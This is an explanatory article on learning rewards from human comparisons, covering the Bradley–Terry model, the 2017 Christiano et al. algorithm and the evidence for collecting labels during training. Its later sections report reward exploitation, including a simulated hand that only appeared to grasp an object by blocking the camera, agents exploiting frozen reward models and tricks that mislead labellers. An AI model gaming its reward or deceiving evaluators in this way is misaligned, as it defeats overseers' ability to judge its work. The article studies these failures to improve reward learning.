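# Active reward modelling: training an agent and a reward model in alternating rounds of human comparisons

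## What does it mean to learn a reward from comparisons?

Active reward modelling is a method for training an agent on a task when nobody has written a formula for success. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one in each. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the agent trains using the model's score as its reward. Training alternates between the two networks. As the agent improves, it produces new behaviour, people compare some of it, and the reward model learns from their answers. The method is called "active" because an algorithm picks the comparisons whose answers should improve the reward model most. It is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is best known for its use in training chatbots, though researchers developed this loop on simulated robots and Atari games.

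Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot or the last few frames of a game, and takes an action. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, here a neural network. After each action the environment supplies a number, the reward, and the sum of the rewards over a whole run is the return. Later rewards often count for slightly less, because they are multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average return. The reward is the agent's only information about the task, so any gap between the reward and what people wanted affects its behaviour.

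Most tasks don't come with a usable reward like the score in a video game. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear which function. A rough substitute tends to produce behaviour that scores well without achieving what was intended. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that engineers often adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent's behaviour looks acceptable. This process already relies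 on human judgement, which reward modelling uses directly.

A person could instead demonstrate the task, but only if they can perform it, and nobody can show a many-jointed robot with a non-human body how to move. A person could also give the reward live at each step, but Christiano and colleagues rule this out because the agents they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would take too much human time. With a reward model, people judge only a small sample of the behaviour, and the network generalises from those judgements to score the rest.

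### Why comparisons and not scores

Someone watching the agent can say which of two behaviours is better without using a rating scale. Scores out of ten are less reliable because people do not share a scale, and one person's scale can shift over an afternoon. Experimenters who collect scores have to train their participants first and sometimes correct the scales afterwards. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes a case in which researchers ran eight extra experiments just to realign scores from seven sessions.

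People can make fewer errors when comparing two things than when scoring them, even though scores also imply a ranking and so might seem at least as informative. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) set seven tasks on the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk, each to 100 people randomly assigned to score or to compare. They then converted the scores into rankings and counted the errors. When people estimated distances between cities, 46% of the rankings derived from scores were wrong, against 17% of the direct comparisons. The gap was only 31% to 29% for advertising taglines, where no true answer exists and the researchers counted disagreements instead. Comparing had a lower error rate and took less time on all seven tasks. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that people compare two things by a different, easier process than scoring each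 and subtracting.

In a more tightly controlled test, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*) had the same experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (Kendall's W of 0.795, on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they came from ratings (0.697).

Christiano and colleagues report that they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores on their robot tasks. But a user study with similar material found some advantages to ratings. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), White, Wu and colleagues had 20 people spend half an hour rating single clips of one to two seconds and another half hour comparing pairs of them. Participants made about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, they found rating less demanding,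 and the agents trained on ratings did as well or better. However, participants only had to rate each clip "good" or "bad", which is much easier than giving a mark out of ten. They also got through more clips per minute when comparing, since each comparison involves two. White and colleagues also warn that ratings may become inconsistent as people tire. The case for comparisons looks strong when the alternative is fine-grained scores, but fairly weak when it is a coarse rating like "good" or "bad".

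Each comparison, however, provides only about one bit of information. It doesn't show how much better the preferred clip was, and the labeller has no way to say that both clips were very bad. Kharyal and colleagues and White and colleagues both make this complaint. The reward model has to infer magnitudes from many such answers, which requires an assumption about how people choose.

### The Bradley–Terry model

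A clip is a short stretch of the agent's observations and actions, usually one or two seconds long, which a person sees as video. A query is a pair of clips shown to a labeller, the person who compares them. The labeller's answer, called a label, is that the first clip is better, the second is better, or the two are equal.

Human comparison labels are noisy, especially when the two options are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and agreed with their own earlier choice 68% of the time. They agreed 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better", and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Raters in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) agreed with one another on 95% of comparisons, partly because many of the pairs differed widely in quality.

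The Bradley–Terry model turns this pattern into a formula. Suppose the reward model gives each step of a clip a reward, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the totals over the first and second clip. The model then sets the chance that a labeller prefers the first clip to

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

If the predicted totals for two clips are 3 and 2, then $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the chance of preferring the first clip is 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%. With equal totals it is 50%, and with the first clip ahead by 3 it is 95%. This chance is a logistic function of the gap between the totals, which climbs steeply around zero and flattens towards 0% and 100% on either side.

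According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. The Elo rating in chess is a close relative, in which the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a win. Here clips take the place of players, and total reward takes the place of points. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. People never label single steps, but the network can learn rewards for them because each kind of step appears in many clips, some preferred and some not.

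Using the plain sum assumes that people compare clips by their total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their example, one clip shows a fast car heading straight for a brick wall but ends before it hits, and another shows the car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because the scrape is the only penalty shown, yet most viewers would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. In a delivery game on a grid, their model predicted people's choices better than the sum did. Most work on reward models still uses the sum, which is far easier to compute because regret depends on knowing what the best policy would have done.

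### What comparisons leave undetermined

Only the difference $R_1 - R_2$ enters the formula. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this means that only differences in reward are identifiable from the labels. If each clip has 25 steps and we add 4 to the reward of every step, the totals of 3 and 2 become 103 and 102, but the chance of preferring the first clip is still 73%. Labels on clips of equal length therefore cannot reveal this offset, no matter how many we collect.

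Whether the offset matters depends on the task. If every run lasts equally long, the offset adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best. If runs can end early, it can reverse what the agent should do. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, and so learns to hurry. If every step is worth two points more, the agent earns one point per step for as long as it stays away from the goal. Both rewards fit the labels equally well. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length runs from their tasks, mainly because an early ending gives the agent a hint about the task, but this also prevents the offset from changing which policy is best. They then shifted and rescaled the reward model's output to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation.

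A subtler version of the problem arises when the queries fall into separate groups. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) states that in the classical case, where every item has its own score, a chain of comparisons has to connect all the items. Otherwise, the scores in each unconnected group can shift relative to the others. A reward model uses one network for all clips, so the scores of different groups are not entirely independent. Still, if no query compares a clip from early in a game with one from late in it, the labels contain no direct evidence about which is worth more, and the result depends on how the network generalises.

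The labels also don't fix the scale of the reward, because the formula implicitly divides the difference in totals by a "temperature" that represents how noisy the labeller is. At a temperature of 1, totals of 3 and 2 give a predicted chance of 73%. Doubling all the rewards makes the totals 6 and 4 and raises the chance to 88%, but doubling the temperature as well brings it back to 73%. The labels would therefore be the same for large rewards with a careless labeller as for small rewards with a careful one. The temperature is usually set to 1, so the scale of the learned reward reflects how consistent the labels were. This ambiguity is mild, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

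Noise in the labels can help reveal the relative sizes of rewards. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is the better choice if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A labeller who never erred would rank the outcomes the same way in both cases, with winning above safety and safety above losing, so the labels would be identical. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that Bradley–Terry noise carries the missing information, because how often people pick the worse option depends on the difference in reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and noise that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With the numbers above, people would choose safety over the win about once in 60,000 answers for a prize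 of 11 and once in 8,000 for a prize of 9, which is too rare for any real set of labels to show the difference. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, people would choose the win 75% or 71% of the time, and repeated queries could distinguish those rates.

### Two costs

The set-up consists of the agent, the reward model and the labeller. Labels take people's time, while experience, meaning the steps the agent takes in its environment, takes computing, or causes wear and tear if the robot is real. For their Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one run cost about $25 and that 5,000 labels, some five hours' work at the US minimum wage, cost about $36, so neither expense was negligible next to the other.

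Feedback efficiency is the performance an agent reaches per label, and sample efficiency is the performance it reaches per step of experience. A method can improve one without changing the other. For example, an on-policy algorithm learns only from the current policy's experience, while an off-policy algorithm also learns from older experience stored in a replay buffer. Switching from an on-policy to an off-policy algorithm usually reduces the number of steps needed, but does not by itself make any label more informative. This distinction is easy to overlook because many experiments use a scripted labeller, a program that answers queries from a known reward hidden from the agent. The program's labels require no human effort, but researchers have to count them as if they did.

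### Two meanings of "passive"

The natural opposite of active reward modelling is passive reward modelling, and that word blurs two separate contrasts.

One is about timing. In static collection, people give all the labels before the agent trains, and the reward model is then frozen. In online collection, they give labels throughout training, on behaviour the agent has recently produced. The other contrast is about choice. Random querying draws pairs uniformly from whatever clips are available. The alternative is a selection rule, a formula that ranks candidate pairs by how useful their labels should be. All four combinations are possible:

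| | Random querying | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Static collection** | People label random pairs from a fixed store of clips before the agent trains | People label the top-ranked pairs from a fixed store before the agent trains |
| **Online collection** | People label random pairs of recent clips at intervals during training | People label the top-ranked pairs of recent clips at intervals during training |

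A run with online random querying collects comparisons throughout training but picks the pairs at random, so it is passive only in how it selects pairs. The arguments for online collection and for a selection rule are independent, so either could hold if the other failed. The argument for online collection is that a changing agent gets into situations the first clips never showed. The argument for a selection rule is that the reward model can already predict the answers for many pairs, so labelling them wastes effort.

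An experiment that compares the bottom right of the table with the top left changes both when people label pairs and how those pairs are picked. If the bottom right does better, we can't tell which change was responsible. To test online collection, an experiment must compare runs that pick pairs the same way but differ in when people label them. A test of a selection rule must compare it with random querying on the same labelling schedule.

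## What happens in one round of training?

The usual reference design for active reward modelling is the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. It collects labels during training and uses a selection rule to choose which pairs people compare. The *Preference Comparisons* page in the manual for imitation, an open-source software library, documents a version that anyone can run. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) still used an adapted form of the algorithm as a baseline for a newer method.

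### Three processes

The algorithm runs three processes at the same time. One trains the agent, a second picks queries and collects labels, and a third fits the reward model.

The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. Christiano and colleagues used existing policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, because these methods work well when the reward keeps changing. They chose advantage actor-critic for the Atari games and trust region policy optimization for the robots.

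To choose queries, the program first cuts short clips from the agent's latest experience. The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, and the program uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. It draws ten times as many random pairs of clips as it needs, and each network predicts the chance that the labeller will prefer the first clip. The program keeps the pairs for which the predictions vary most. If the networks predict 90%, 50% and 20% for a pair, at least one is badly wrong, and a label will help correct it. If all three predict 73%, the program probably skips the pair. Christiano and colleagues call this rule a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than random querying.

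Besides picking a clip or calling a tie, the labeller can answer "can't tell". The program throws those answers away and stores the rest.

In reward fitting, the program trains the three networks to predict the stored labels. Each network trains on its own random resample of the labels, so their predictions tend to differ more where labels are scarce. The agent's reward is the average of the three networks' outputs. Before averaging, the program shifts and rescales each network's output separately so that a network with large outputs doesn't dominate.

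Experience passes from agent training to query selection, labels pass from query selection to reward fitting, and updated reward networks pass back to the agent. An independent reproduction on GitHub, *learning from human preferences*, explains how this works when the processes run asynchronously. The agent produces clips much faster than a person can judge them, so its process sends a new clip only when the queue is empty and drops the rest. Labels are too valuable to drop, so the labelling program waits until each one is in the queue. The agent's process keeps its own copy of the reward network, which updates automatically as fitting proceeds.

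The algorithm is easier to read if the three processes take turns:

```
policy        <- untrained network
reward model  <- 3 untrained networks
labels        <- answers to queries about the untrained policy's clips
fit the reward model to labels

repeat until the agent has used up its allowance of experience:

    # agent training
    run the policy and record its observations and actions
    reward for each step <- average of the 3 networks' rescaled scores
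    update the policy to raise the sum of these rewards

    # query selection
    draw 10 x k random pairs of clips from recent experience
    for each pair, get 3 predictions of P(first clip preferred)
    send the k pairs with the highest variance to the labeller
    add the answers to labels, leaving out "can't tell"

    # reward fitting
    for each of the 3 networks:
        draw a random resample of labels, with replacement
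        adjust the network to lower its loss on the resample
```

For the first labels, people compare clips of an agent moving at random, because it has not been trained yet. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 such labels and fitted the reward model to them before the agent started learning. They worried that an agent trained on scores from an untrained reward model could learn a bad policy and never recover.

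### One label through the loss

The "loss" in the last line of the pseudocode measures how badly the reward model predicts the labels. It is the cross-entropy between the predictions and the answers:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1) \,\right]$$

The sum runs over all labelled pairs, and $P$ is the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that the labeller prefers one clip to the other. The labeller's answer sets $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, which are 1 and 0 if the labeller preferred the first clip, 0 and 1 if the second, and ½ each for a tie.

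In the earlier example, the clips had totals of 3 and 2, and the predicted chance that the labeller prefers the first was 73%. This pair adds −ln 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss if the labeller prefers the first clip, −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they prefer the second, and the average of the two, 0.81, if they call it a tie.

Fitting changes the network's weights to lower the loss. The push on each clip's total equals the gap between the prediction and the labeller's answer. When the labeller agrees with the prediction, the gap is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and the two totals move slightly further apart. When the labeller disagrees, the gap is 0.73, so the totals are pushed towards each other almost three times as strongly. A tie also pushes them together, with a strength of 0.23. Because each total is a plain sum, every step in a clip gets the same push, including steps that had nothing to do with the labeller's choice.

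Christiano and colleagues made one change to the Bradley–Terry formula. In the original, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between the totals grows, but a real person can press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. They therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. The prediction for totals of 3 and 2 becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.71,$$

and the two possible losses become 0.35 and 1.23.

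That is a small change, but the assumption matters more when the gap between the totals is large. If the totals differ by 10, the plain formula gives a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that the labeller prefers the worse clip. A single mistaken label then adds 10 to the loss and has close to the maximum effect on the network's weights. Under the 10% assumption, no answer has a predicted chance below 5%, so no label can add more than 3.0 to the loss. The same mistake would have less than a thousandth of its previous effect on the weights.

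### Where the design came from

Three earlier projects had most of the parts of this method. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) used a loop in which the agent demonstrates a behaviour, an expert judges whether it beats the best one so far, and the agent updates its model of the expert's preferences before choosing what to demonstrate next. Each judgement covered a whole run. On two small simulated tasks, with a program acting as the expert, about 15 judgements were enough to match a method that learns from an expert's demonstration. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used pairs of short clips instead and preferred queries on which plausible policies disagreed. Both clips had to start from the same situation, which requires a simulator that can jump to any state, and a program gave all the answers. *Active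 Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) trained a policy and a separate reward model together and asked a person for numerical ratings only when the reward model was uncertain. The reward model's only input was the forces at the fingertips of a real robot hand, which learned to grasp a box in three trials of 6, 12 and 27 queries. The last trial took more queries because a thumb joint broke partway through.

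Christiano and colleagues kept the loop, the short clips and the use of uncertainty to choose queries. They replaced simple reward formulas over a few chosen features with deep networks that read joint positions or screen images, and they let the two clips in a pair start from different situations. Deep networks need far more data, so Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues. The human time rose less than tenfold because the clips were short.

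### Removing other clues to the task

In an experiment on learning from labels, the experimenter has to make sure that the agent can't work out the task in some other way. The least obvious clue is when a run ends. Many standard test tasks stop early if the robot falls over or the player's character dies. If a reward model has learned nothing and gives +1 for every step, an agent that maximises this score will try to make runs last as long as possible. It will therefore learn not to fall over, and the experimenter may credit the labels for this.

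According to the manual for the open-source library imitation, one bit of information, the sign of a constant reward, is enough to solve two popular test tasks. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole balanced, the run ends when the pole falls, so any constant positive reward teaches the agent to keep it up. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, the run ends at the top, so any constant negative reward teaches the agent to get there quickly. The manual also cites an experiment in which GAIL, an algorithm meant to imitate an expert, reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations.

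*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a test for this bias. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the run. Every step is worth +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that tends to end runs early does well in the negative version and badly in the positive one, and the reverse is true for an algorithm that tends to prolong them. Both versions are needed because a good result on only one could be due to the bias.

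Christiano and colleagues made every run the same length. In the simulated robot tasks, a run continues after the robot falls. The true reward includes a penalty for falling, but the agent never sees this penalty and has to learn it from the labels. In the Atari games, the agent gets no signal when it loses a life or when the game restarts, so it experiences one continuous game. The scripted labeller penalizes these events in every game except Pong.

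They also covered the score with a black patch in all seven games so that the reward model couldn't read it. They blacked out the count of remaining enemies in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro as well. For the robots, they removed the usual penalty for using large forces at the joints, since a person watching a video can't see those forces.

By default, the imitation library no longer runs this algorithm on tasks whose runs vary in length. Users can override this check, which is sometimes reasonable according to the manual. For example, if a run ends when a robot falls over but the task is to solve a Rubik's cube, the ending reveals little about what the agent has to learn.

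### Results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. They compared training with human labels, training with a scripted labeller that never made mistakes, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

The human labellers were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received short instructions for each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. For the Atari games, they first played the game for five minutes. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

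With 700 human labels per task, the algorithm nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight simulated robot tasks, although training was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 scripted labels, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave better guidance because it assigned positive values to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. In the published version of their paper, they add that the cause could also be a difference in the scale of the rewards or a setting that encouraged the agent to explore.

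The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels each. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 scripted labels were enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning or come close. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on scripted labels got near that level but took longer. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never matched ordinary reinforcement learning. Human labels usually worked about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may be because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, or worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels on a few stages of the agent's learning.

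Qbert was the clearest failure. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), a blog post about the same work, says the system "failed to work at all" in games like Qbert and Breakout. This is harsher than the paper, which reports Breakout scores of 20 to 50 with scripted labels.

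On two tasks, the agent learned better from people's judgements than from the built-in reward. In the racing game Enduro, the agent has to overtake other cars, but it rarely does so by random exploration, so it can learn little from the built-in reward. Human labellers favoured clips in which the agent made some progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels beat the one trained on the built-in reward. It did no better than DQN, a different learning algorithm that uses the built-in reward, so its advantage was only over one particular algorithm.

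On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human labels clearly worked better than scripted ones. But the contractors' instructions made standing upright the first priority and speed only a tiebreaker. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less helpful, so the result reflects good instructions as much as the labellers' good judgement.

Each human result comes from a single training run, while the scripted results average five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games. Reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs, so small differences between human and scripted labels on any one task mean little, though the broad pattern across 15 tasks is better supported.

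### Behaviour that had no reward

Christiano and colleagues also tried three tasks that had no built-in reward. Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 queries, which took less than an hour of human time. A simulated two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 queries. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 queries to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the scenery confused it.

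OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post by part of the team, adds that the backflipping agent needed about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand. This reward multiplied the speed of the backward roll by a factor that depended on height and other measurements. It worked, but the flips looked clumsier than those learned from human comparisons. These demonstrations are weaker evidence than the benchmark results because the researchers labelled the clips themselves and judged success only by how the videos looked.

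The same post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. More labels of the original video would not have helped, because labellers who judged it honestly would still have given the wrong answer.

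The GitHub reproduction, *learning from human preferences*, suggests that much of the original design is optional on easy tasks. It omits the ensemble, the selection rule, the 10% assumption and most of the safeguards against overfitting. It still learned to play Pong from scripted labels and to drive alongside other cars in Enduro from human ones. The Enduro run took about two and a half hours: an hour to label 500 pairs of random behaviour, half an hour to fit the reward model, and an hour to train the agent while labelling continued. Its author notes that the labels covered nearly every position a car could have on the track, so the reward model may have memorised the answers. If so, the experiment is little evidence of how well the model generalises.

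### What the labels cost

An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps. People compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which came to 275,000 steps, or about half of one percent of the agent's experience. Paying a person to reward every step would have cost hundreds of times more than the computing.

With the reward model, labour and computing costs were close, at about $36 for 5,000 labels and $25 for computing. The labour cost is based on 3.6 seconds per label, without breaks, and the computing cost covers about one day on a rented machine with a single graphics processor. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since computing would soon make up most of the cost.

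Leike and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the paper, were less satisfied. They wrote that the method would have to need fewer than the several hundred to several thousand comparisons it used per task before it could suit real-world problems. The two views are compatible because the estimate applies only to labels that almost anyone can give in a few seconds. If each query took a specialist one minute at $100 an hour, 5,000 labels would cost about $8,300, and needing half as many would matter far more than saving the $25.

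## Why collect labels during training rather than beforehand?

Researchers collect labels during training because a reward model is accurate only for behaviour that resembles the clips it was trained on, and the agent's behaviour changes as it trains. Gathering every label beforehand would be simpler, since people could do all the comparisons in one go, researchers could fit the reward model once, and the agent would never have to adapt to a changing reward.

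The first clips show a robot twitching on the floor or a Pong paddle missing the ball, and the reward model learns which of them people prefer. As the agent trains on that model, its behaviour changes, and it more often reaches situations unlike those in the labelled clips. The reward model has to extrapolate to these situations, and it overrates some behaviour and underrates other behaviour.

These errors don't cancel out, because training favours whatever scores highest. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 equally good behaviours, and the reward model's errors on them average zero with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the model will overrate the top-scoring behaviour by about 3.2. If the standard deviation were only 0.1, as it might be for behaviour close to the training clips, the model would overrate it by about 0.3. An agent that can choose between familiar and unfamiliar behaviour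 will therefore tend to settle on unfamiliar behaviour with an inflated score. This is reward exploitation, in which the agent raises the reward model's score through behaviour that people would not prefer. The agent can do this without recognising the error, because training reinforces high-scoring behaviour whether or not the score is deserved.

Online collection lets people correct such errors after they appear. If an exploit takes up 20% of the agent's time, 32% of randomly drawn pairs show it in exactly one of the two clips, and the labels on those pairs lower its score. If it takes up 1%, only 2% of pairs do. The correction therefore strengthens as the exploit becomes more common, but it can come too late. If the exploit fills every recent clip, both clips in each new query show it, and the labels provide no evidence that other behaviour is better.

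### Labelling only the first clips

Christiano and colleagues tested static collection by collecting all the labels at the start of training and leaving the rest of their algorithm unchanged. They used 700 scripted labels for each robot task and 5,000 for each Atari game. The ordinary Atari runs had 5,500 labels, which put the static Atari runs at a slight disadvantage.

The agents trained on early labels performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues argue that this happened because the agent keeps encountering new situations, so a reward model fitted at the start captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can produce bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots over and over. An untrained player loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably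 contained many misses and very few winning shots. If so, the reward model learned that missing the ball is bad but hardly anything about how to score.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training. The experiment shows only that comparisons of random behaviour are a poor guide to skilled behaviour, because all the early clips came from an agent that had learned nothing. A fixed set of labels that included skilled play might have done better.

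### Freezing a well-trained reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) came close to testing this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games with a version of the 2017 algorithm that first imitates an expert's recorded games. Each full run used 6,800 labels, with 500 collected at the start and the rest spread over 50 million steps at a declining rate. Training alternated between 100,000 steps of play with a fixed reward model and refitting it on all the labels so far. The program drew its queries at random, so no selection rule affected the results.

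They then froze the finished reward model from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch for another 50 million steps. This should have been easier, because the frozen model had already learned from labels on every stage of play and the new agent could use it from the first step.

The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with online labels in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Agents trained with online labels had averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. In all three games, the new agent found loopholes in the frozen reward model, and its predicted reward climbed steeply while its true score collapsed.

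Ibarz and colleagues trace some of these loopholes to timing. The reward model usually matched the true score well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, and an agent can exploit rewards that arrive at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if a model rewards approaching a treasure as well as taking it, an agent can collect more reward by approaching it repeatedly. The first agent may have had the same opportunities, but whenever it used one often, the labeller saw clips of the exploit and the next refit lowered the exploit's reward.

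This is stronger evidence for online collection than the 2017 test, because the frozen model had as many labels as the original and those labels covered skilled play. Good coverage of one agent's history did not make the model reliable for a second agent that learned by a different route, though the large drops occurred in only three of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues chose those three because agents rarely learn to play them well without demonstrations.

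Online labels did not fully prevent exploitation. Ibarz and colleagues also saw performance fall temporarily during online training while the predicted reward rose, especially when they added mistakes to the labels. They found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. How long an exploit lasts depends partly on how often people label. In the runs with human labellers, people labelled new clips about every six hours, and the agent took 1.2 million steps in that time.

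### When a fixed store of clips is enough

Collecting labels beforehand can work if the agent also stays close to the labelled behaviour. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) starts with a fixed set of recorded runs. A program cuts the runs into clips, picks a pair with a selection rule, gets a label, refits the reward model and repeats. After the last label, the reward model scores every recorded step, and the agent trains by offline reinforcement learning, which uses only stored experience. This suits tasks where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive.

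Offline algorithms limit reward exploitation because they keep the policy near the recorded actions. Shin and colleagues mostly used advantage-weighted regression, which trains the policy to copy the actions in the store but gives each a weight of

$$\exp\left(\frac{R - V}{\beta}\right),$$

where $R$ is the return that followed the action, $V$ is the return expected from that situation, and $\beta$ sets how selective the copying is. If an action did better than expected by $\beta$, it counts 2.7 times as much as an average one. If it did worse by $\beta$, it counts 0.37 times as much. An action that is not in the store is never copied, so the reward model's errors about it cannot attract the agent directly.

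The same restraint makes the reward less important. If every reward is zero, every weight is 1, and the agent imitates the store. Shin and colleagues trained agents on 17 standard tasks with the true reward, with zero reward and with the same constant reward at every step. On 12 of the tasks, the meaningless rewards lowered performance by less than 20% on their measure, if at all. An agent trained on recordings of an expert controlling the one-legged Hopper scored 572 with the true reward and 617 with a constant one. A good result on such a task is therefore almost no evidence that the reward model learned what people want.

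The more informative tests used varied or aimless recordings. In one, the recordings held a million steps of a ball rolling between random points in a maze, and the task was to reach a particular place. After 15 scripted labels, the agent came close to its performance with the true reward. In a larger maze, 15 labels were not enough. In a pilot study with six people, also in the larger maze, the best version of the method scored 122.6, against 134.6 with the true reward.

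The agent could also learn behaviour that no recording showed in full. In an open maze, it learned to circle anticlockwise indefinitely, although the recordings contained only trips between random points. The clips included separate pieces of the circuit, people preferred those that went anticlockwise, and the offline algorithm joined them together. Another set of recordings contained 1,000 runs in which a cart with a pole on top was pushed at random. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 out of 200 steps in the recordings, and 111 after training. When the aim was to spin the pole anticlockwise, the average rose from 72 steps to 190.

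Random recordings were enough for the pole because random pushes swing it through nearly every position. They would not be enough for most Atari games, where random play never gets far. Static collection is a reasonable choice if the recordings already contain the pieces of good behaviour and the agent has little freedom to stray from them. The failures with static labels in Atari came from combining a fixed reward model with an agent that could go anywhere in the game. Shin and colleagues did not compare static with online collection, so their results don't show how many labels each would need to reach the same performance.

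### Behaviour that misleads the labeller

Collecting labels during training corrects the reward model only if people can see what the agent is doing wrong. Evaluators would have approved the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object every time they saw it. According to OpenAI, the algorithm can perform only as well as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviours look correct.

Collecting labels during training can make matters worse when the agent can use a trick that looks good to people but doesn't accomplish the task. If the labels were gathered beforehand, the trick would earn a high reward only if the reward model happened to overrate it. But when labels are collected during training, the agent tries the trick, people approve of what they see, and the next refit of the reward model raises the trick's score. The reward model then predicts the labels more accurately but is a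 worse guide to the task.

A short clip can also hide part of what happened. When Ibarz and colleagues used human labellers for Pong and Breakout, the labellers gave more weight to hitting the ball than to scoring points. The learned reward therefore sometimes favoured losing the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. A clip lasted only 1.7 seconds, so a labeller could see the hit without seeing the loss that led to it. These runs used labels collected during training. Ibarz and colleagues classed the problem as a difference between the game's reward and the labeller's, not as reward hacking, which may be why it does not count against their finding that exploitation persisted only with frozen reward models.

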